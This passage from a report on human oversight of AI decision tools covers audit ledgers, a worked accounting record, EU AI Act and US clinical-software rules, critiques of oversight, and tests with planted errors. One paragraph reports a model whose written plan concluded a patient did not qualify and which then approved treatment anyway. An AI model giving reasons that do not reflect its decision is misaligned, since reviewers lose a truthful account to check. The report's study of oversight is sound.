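hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, ∥ joins the two, and SHA256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes entry 5, its stored hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks the link to entry 6. But the method uses no secret, so anyone who controls the whole ledger could alter entry 5 and recalculate its hash and all later ones. To guard against this, the organisation can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor.

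Seck tested the design on 11 appeals against insurers that had refused to pay for a treatment. He reports 10 correct decisions for Cognitive Core, and six and five for two simpler ways of prompting a model, but his case-by-case table shows nine, five and four. Both of the errors the table shows for Cognitive Core were in cases that would have waited for a person, so he counts no "silent errors" (wrong decisions that take effect without review).

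The test gives very little evidence that Cognitive Core can detect its own errors. The two simpler methods had no way to send a case to a person, so all their errors were bound to be silent. Cognitive Core held back seven of the 11 cases, and holding back seven at random would still have caught both errors 38% of the time (7/11 × 6/10).

It does show that a model's recorded reasoning can contradict its decision. In one of the simpler methods, the model wrote a long plan before deciding. In some cases it correctly concluded in the plan that the patient did not meet the criteria, then approved the treatment anyway. A ledger would preserve that plan even though the plan had not determined the decision. A reviewer should read an AI's written reasons as claims to check, not as a reliable account of what produced the answer.

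### One decision from start to finish

The following invented record follows the accounting protocol and is based on an example that Huang and colleagues sketch. The accountant has to decide whether there is substantial doubt that a furniture maker can stay in business for the next 12 months.

| No. | Time, 12 October 2026 | Event | What the software stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:10 | Accountant opens the case | Versions and hashes of four documents: cash forecast, loan agreement, default notice, email from management |
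| 2 | 10:31:45 | First judgement | "No substantial doubt." Confidence 65. Evidence: the forecast, and the email, in which management expects a new loan |
| 3 | 10:31:52 | AI output appears | Model version 4.2, instructions version 7, full input and output. "Substantial doubt." Claim A: the lender declared a default on 3 September (default notice, page 1). Claim B: cash runs out in May (forecast, closing cash row). Claim C: the file contains no signed agreement for a new loan. Missing: confirmation from the new lender |
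| 4 | 10:33:20 | Accountant opens the default notice | Page 1, open for 2 minutes 45 seconds |
| 5 | 10:36:30 | Accountant opens the forecast | Closing cash row, open for 1 minute 30 seconds |
| 6 | 10:44:10 | Answers about the advice | Agreement 6 out of 7. "I gave the email too much weight." Claim B disputed: cash runs out in July |
| 7 | 10:52:30 | Final decision, signed | "Substantial doubt. The lender can demand repayment now, and the new loan is only an expectation. Claim B corrected to July, which does not change the conclusion." |

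Claim B cites a real document and the right row, but the month is wrong. The accountant found the error because she opened the forecast. If she hadn't, her final report might well have repeated the error.

Claim C needs a different kind of source, the list of documents in event 1, because no page can prove that an agreement is absent. If the company signed an agreement last week and nobody added it to the file, the claim is misleading about the company even though it is true of the file.

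Event 2 shows that the accountant changed her mind after seeing the AI output, but the record does not show whether she was right to do so. Later events may not settle this either, because a company can survive even when the doubt about it was justified.

### What a log can detect and what it cannot prove

Software can detect many breaches of the protocol by comparing entries in such a record. Each check leaves a gap.

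| Breach | How software detects it | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI output appears before the first judgement | Event 3 has a lower number than event 2 | She had already asked a chatbot on her phone |
| Someone rewrites the first judgement later | The text no longer matches its hash | She typed a careless guess to unlock the panel |
| A cited document is missing or altered | The file list or hash does not match | The document is genuine but does not support the claim |
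| She signs without opening a source | No opening event before event 7 | She opened the page and did not read it |
| A disputed claim has no answer | The dispute has no matching entry | She wrote "addressed" and did nothing |
| Someone else signs | The signature does not match the user's login | She signed a colleague's work unread |

Events need sequence numbers as well as timestamps, because two events can have the same timestamp. The software should also record when the output appeared on the screen, not only when the model produced it, since an output that nobody has seen cannot influence a judgement.

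A log cannot prove that the accountant thought about the decision. The accountant could have spent the 2 minutes and 45 seconds in event 4 reading carefully or talking on the phone. A well-written reason could be the AI's own text, lightly edited, just as the clinicians in Nairobi could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes. Stricter rules do not solve this, because if the software requires at least two minutes on each source, people will learn to leave the page open that long.

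Patterns across many records are more informative than any single record. If someone always enters a confidence of 50, changes every answer to match the AI and signs within seconds, a manager has good reason to ask why. But an expert who works quickly with a very accurate AI could produce a similar pattern, so the pattern alone does not prove a fault.

The best available evidence that people are checking is that they catch errors. The fault in Allegheny County tested this by accident. An organisation can test it deliberately by adding a few practice cases in which the AI output cites the wrong row or a source that contradicts it. Staff should know that there are practice cases but not which ones they are, and no real client or patient should depend on the result. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the organisation knows that its records, however complete, do not reflect real checking.

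## Legal duties of oversight and record-keeping: the EU AI Act and the US rule on clinical software

A hospital or an accounting firm can keep records and carry out checks of this kind voluntarily. The EU's AI Act will make some of them compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the courts, and systems that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. The Act places duties on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it.

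| Article | Who has the duty | Duty | Does it fix who judges first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build a system that can log events automatically | No |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that explain the system's abilities, limits and oversight measures | No |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | No |
| 14(5) | Provider and deployer | Have two people confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Yes, the people judge after the AI |
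| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | No |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep logs | No |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the AI's role to a person whom a decision has harmed | No |

Leaving open who judges first was sensible, because the experiments on this question have conflicting results. A general rule requiring the human to judge first would have outlawed the Swedish screening protocol, in which radiologists see the AI's risk score from the start.

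A provider can still set a binding order for who judges first. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the text in force since July 2026, lets providers build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for deployers to carry out. Its *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, although they can still organise their own staff and resources. A supplier of mammography software could therefore tell hospitals to hide the score until the radiologist has recorded a judgement, and a hospital that ignored that instruction would risk breaking the law. Neither article specifically requires the supplier to show that its chosen order improves decisions.

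### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act does not mention the opposite error, under-reliance. Yet in several of the data sets that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, clinicians rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. A hospital that responds to Article 14 only by warning its doctors not to trust the AI could therefore make their decisions worse.

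Awareness may not reduce over-reliance much either. The physicians who followed errors planted in a language model's output had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. A provider could probably claim to have raised awareness by putting a paragraph in the manual, which would do even less than the course.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, calls the division of responsibility between providers and deployers asymmetric. Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, but the deployer controls the workload, the time for each case and what happens to staff who disagree with the AI. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers "the necessary support" but does not specify how much time that means.

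The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also amended the AI Act to weaken a more general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures that support AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure that their staff are sufficiently AI-literate. Article 26 still requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have competence and training.

### Two people to confirm a face match

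The Act comes closest to prescribing a protocol for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a street camera with a watch list:

1. The system searches a database and reports a match.
2. At least two competent people separately verify it.
3. Nobody may act on the match unless both confirm it.
4. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the log must show when the system was in use, which database it searched, what input led to the match and who verified it.

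This is an AI-first protocol, because both people know that the system has reported a match. It can catch false matches but cannot find a person the system missed. It is stricter than a tie-break, where the match would stand if one person agreed with the AI.

Suppose that each verifier wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and rightly confirms 90% of true ones. Of 1,000 false matches, one verifier would let through 200, and two independent verifiers would let through 40. If knowing the first verifier's decision leads the second to agree with 70% of the wrong confirmations, 140 would get through. In this invented example, most of the protection depends on the second verifier's independence. Even verifiers who work separately may make the same mistake about two similar faces. Requiring two independent confirmations would also reduce the share of true matches confirmed from 90% to 81%.

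The log must identify the verifiers, but Article 12 does not expressly require the log to record their separate answers or the order in which they gave them, so an inspector might be unable to tell whether the second person simply followed the first. People who share responsibility may also leave it to each other. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, found this risk when they applied a framework for oversight to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

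The two-person rule also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses where the requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of remote identification, so the rule may not apply where it would matter most.

### Logs and the right to an explanation

For other high-risk systems, Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. These logs cover part of the link between an output and its inputs. The article does not expressly require a record of what a person thought before seeing the output, whether she overrode it, or why. A hospital could therefore comply with Article 12 and still be unable to calculate its rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

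Deployers have to keep logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short to learn the outcome of many of the decisions in the earlier cases. Cancers missed by breast screening can take two years to appear, and researchers in Dane County followed defendants for two years. If a hospital deletes its logs after six months, it can no longer trace the AI output behind many of the cancers it missed. Six months is a minimum, so a hospital can reasonably keep logs until it knows the outcome, if data protection law allows it.

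The right to an explanation is another reason to keep records. Under *Article 86* of the EU AI Act, a person can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision was based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure systems, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A hospital's use of AI in a medical device therefore does not by itself give a patient this right.

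In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that an explanation should enable people to recognise and challenge violations of their rights. BEUC says the explanation should include the system's purpose and the specific personal data used.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan after an employee has seen a low credit score. The bank can say whether the score changed her mind only if it recorded her judgement before she saw the score. Article 86 does not require such a record, but an organisation that expects many requests for explanations has a good reason to keep one.

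### Later dates and unfinished standards

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. AI for recruitment would therefore come under the rules about eight months before AI in a medical device. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so organisations should check its starting date separately.

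The duties for medical devices could also narrow. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit AI Act requirements for certain products where other EU product law already gives equivalent protection, so a hospital planning for 2028 cannot yet be sure which oversight duties the AI Act will impose.

The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. These standards turn general legal duties into requirements that engineers can test. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to have met the corresponding duties.

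| Draft standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, international | Final draft in June 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, European | Sent to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight, European | Published for comment in August 2026 |

Information on the status of the logging standards comes from *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) and from the European draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN, the German standards institute, set 7 October 2026 as the closing date for comments on its draft on oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

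The oversight draft covers reviews after the event, interventions triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. DIN lists clauses on testing for automation bias and on keeping biometric reviewers independent, which could fill two of the gaps in the Act. The contents list has no heading on who should judge first. Organisations can use the draft to plan, but its requirements may change before it is final.

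### A US exemption for advice that clinicians can check

In the US, a clinician's ability to check the advice can free software from regulation as a medical device. Congress created this exemption for clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
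- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional rather than to a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The AI systems for mammograms and colonoscopy fail the first condition, however well they explain their outputs. For software that works with text, the fourth condition often determines whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review it. Suppose two programs recommend the same drug. One shows the patient's test results and the guideline passage it applied, while the other shows only the drug's name. The first may reach hospitals without FDA review, but the second may need review because its recommendation can't be traced.

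To make independent review possible, the FDA's 2022 guidance recommended giving clinicians a plain-language account of the software's purpose, inputs, logic, underlying data and any clinical test results. The software should also identify relevant patient information that is missing. The guidance treated sepsis alarms as devices because a clinician facing an emergency may not have time to check the basis for an alert.

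In January 2026 the FDA announced that it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The 2022 guidance had treated a single recommendation as a reason to regulate the software as a device, partly because of automation bias. The change makes sense where there is only one proper treatment, because listing worse options would not help anyone, but it also makes the clinician's own check more important.

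The exemption requires that a clinician be able to review the basis for the software's advice, even if she never does. A link to a guideline may satisfy the condition even if nobody opens it. A tool like the one in the Nairobi clinics gives a reason with each alert, but a clinician who reads only that reason, which the language model generated, has not independently reviewed the basis for the alert. To do that, she needs the underlying evidence and enough time to compare it with the advice.

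US law therefore regulates clinical software less when a human can review its output, while the EU requires human oversight of the systems it regulates. Neither the US exemption nor the general EU duty specifies whether the human or the software must judge first. The US approach is riskier if clinicians rarely check the output, because the software may have come into use without any regulator examining it.

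### Green's case against oversight rules

Both approaches assume that a person can catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green challenged this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they follow wrong advice, override right advice and often cannot tell the two apart. The policies still present the human reviewer as a safeguard, which makes it easier for agencies to justify flawed tools and to blame the front-line worker when a tool causes harm.

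Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency intends. It could then adopt the algorithm only after democratic review and approval. Green calls this a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight.

Much of the evidence on advice supports his doubts about people's ability, but the screeners in Allegheny County caught wrong scores without any warning, so oversight is possible in some settings. His claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is plausible but harder to establish, because it would require evidence that agencies would have rejected some of those tools without a human reviewer to point to.

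Green's proposal could also delay a useful tool, because the best evidence about oversight comes from live use. The child protection trial by Grimon and Mills found fewer injuries when teams saw a risk score, which a laboratory test could not have shown. An agency could meet most of Green's demand by introducing a tool in a random half of cases and making wider use depend on the results. It should compare those results with those of its unaided decisions, which also contain errors.

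### Attempts to make oversight work

Gaube and colleagues accept that the presence of a human can create an illusion of control and turn an individual overseer into a scapegoat. They respond by defining oversight more broadly than one person checking one output. Their framework has at least three layers:

- In real-time oversight, a person such as a radiologist corrects individual outputs.
- In systemic oversight, developers or managers look for patterns across many cases and change the system or the way people use it.
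- In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

The systemic layer answers part of Green's argument well. An analyst with a year of records can notice that sepsis software misses two-thirds of cases, which a nurse who sees one alert at a time cannot. Overseers at this level still need the right information, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to intervene, and there must be an intervention they can carry out in the time available.

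Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The easiest way for people to achieve this is to take over when the system fails. Detecting wrong outputs is harder, and hardest of all is synergy, in which people and the system together perform better than either would alone. An organisation should decide which of these it expects from its overseers, because someone who can take over during a power cut may still be poor at spotting a wrong diagnosis.

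The researchers turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that it clarified responsibilities and exposed risks that people might have overlooked. They did not measure whether it reduced harm, so the framework helps an agency plan its oversight but does not supply the evidence that Green wants.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people with relevant expertise to try the work themselves. They held workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science, using this protocol:

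1. OpenAI's o4-mini model marked students' answers to exercises.
2. Each participant received 82 answers with the AI's marks and a sample solution, and had 20 minutes to check them.
3. The participants looked for wrong marks and reflected on how they had worked. The researchers collected these reflections.
4. In a second session, the groups designed an interface for the task on paper.

The time limit left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded marks, or to concentrate on borderline cases. They wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its marks, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with other overseers.

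Faas and colleagues combined these needs with research on job satisfaction to produce 12 design considerations. Their study adds motivation to the requirements for oversight. A bored reviewer may stop looking for errors even if she has the skill to find them. But twelve people's experiences cannot show whether a better interface would help reviewers catch more mistakes. The study weakly supports directing people's attention to the AI's known weaknesses, and an organisation that does this should still check some other cases at random.

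### Testing oversight with known errors

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but sets no minimum rate for catching errors. Gaube and colleagues point out that compliance criteria are hard to put into practice and that standard tests may be insufficient. An organisation can still measure part of what matters if it expands the use of planted practice cases into a controlled test:

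1. It collects past cases with established answers, including some that the AI got wrong, and alters further outputs to create other realistic errors.
2. It mixes these cases into ordinary work, and makes sure that no decision on them can affect a real person.
3. Some reviewers, chosen at random, see the AI output. Others judge the same cases without it. The reviewer's decision stands for the purposes of the test.
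4. The software records each decision, and the organisation compares it with the established answer.

The unaided group is necessary because people can make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its output, as the Spanish trial of simulated consultations showed.

The test also has to count correct outputs that reviewers override, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error. Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and f the share of right outputs that they wrongly override. For a decision with two possible answers, oversight reduces the total number of errors only if

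eh > (1 − e)f.

This is another form of the "human correction" condition from Campagner and colleagues. The table applies it to 1,000 cases in which the AI makes 50 errors and reviewers correct 80% of them.

| Right outputs wrongly overridden | AI errors that remain | New human errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| 10% | 10 | 95 | 105 |

If reviewers catch 80% of the AI's errors, they reduce total errors only if they wrongly override fewer than about 4.2% of its correct outputs. If the AI were wrong in only 1% of cases, the limit would be about 0.8%. Oversight of a very accurate system can therefore easily do more harm than good, unless the errors reviewers catch are much more serious than those they introduce. An organisation should decide how to weigh the two kinds of error before the test starts.

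The test also needs enough planted errors. If reviewers catch 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 out of 100, it is 71% to 87%. Planting 100 errors in no more than one case in 20 requires at least 2,000 cases, which is feasible for a screening programme but not for a small court. Planting errors more often would shorten the test, but it might make reviewers more alert than they are in normal work.

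A good test result would apply only to the kinds of error tested. Reviewers who catch miscalculated scores may still miss a flaw in the model. They may also judge each case reasonably while treating one group more harshly on average, which only an analysis of many real decisions would reveal.

People can also behave differently when their decisions have consequences. A reviewer loses nothing by rejecting a practice output, but a judge who overrides a recommendation to detain someone may face public blame. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people who had come to rely on an AI's direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors, and recommends testing whether users detect failures after repeated exposure. An organisation should therefore repeat the test after several months of ordinary use, and examine real overrides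 to see whether people act on the errors they find.
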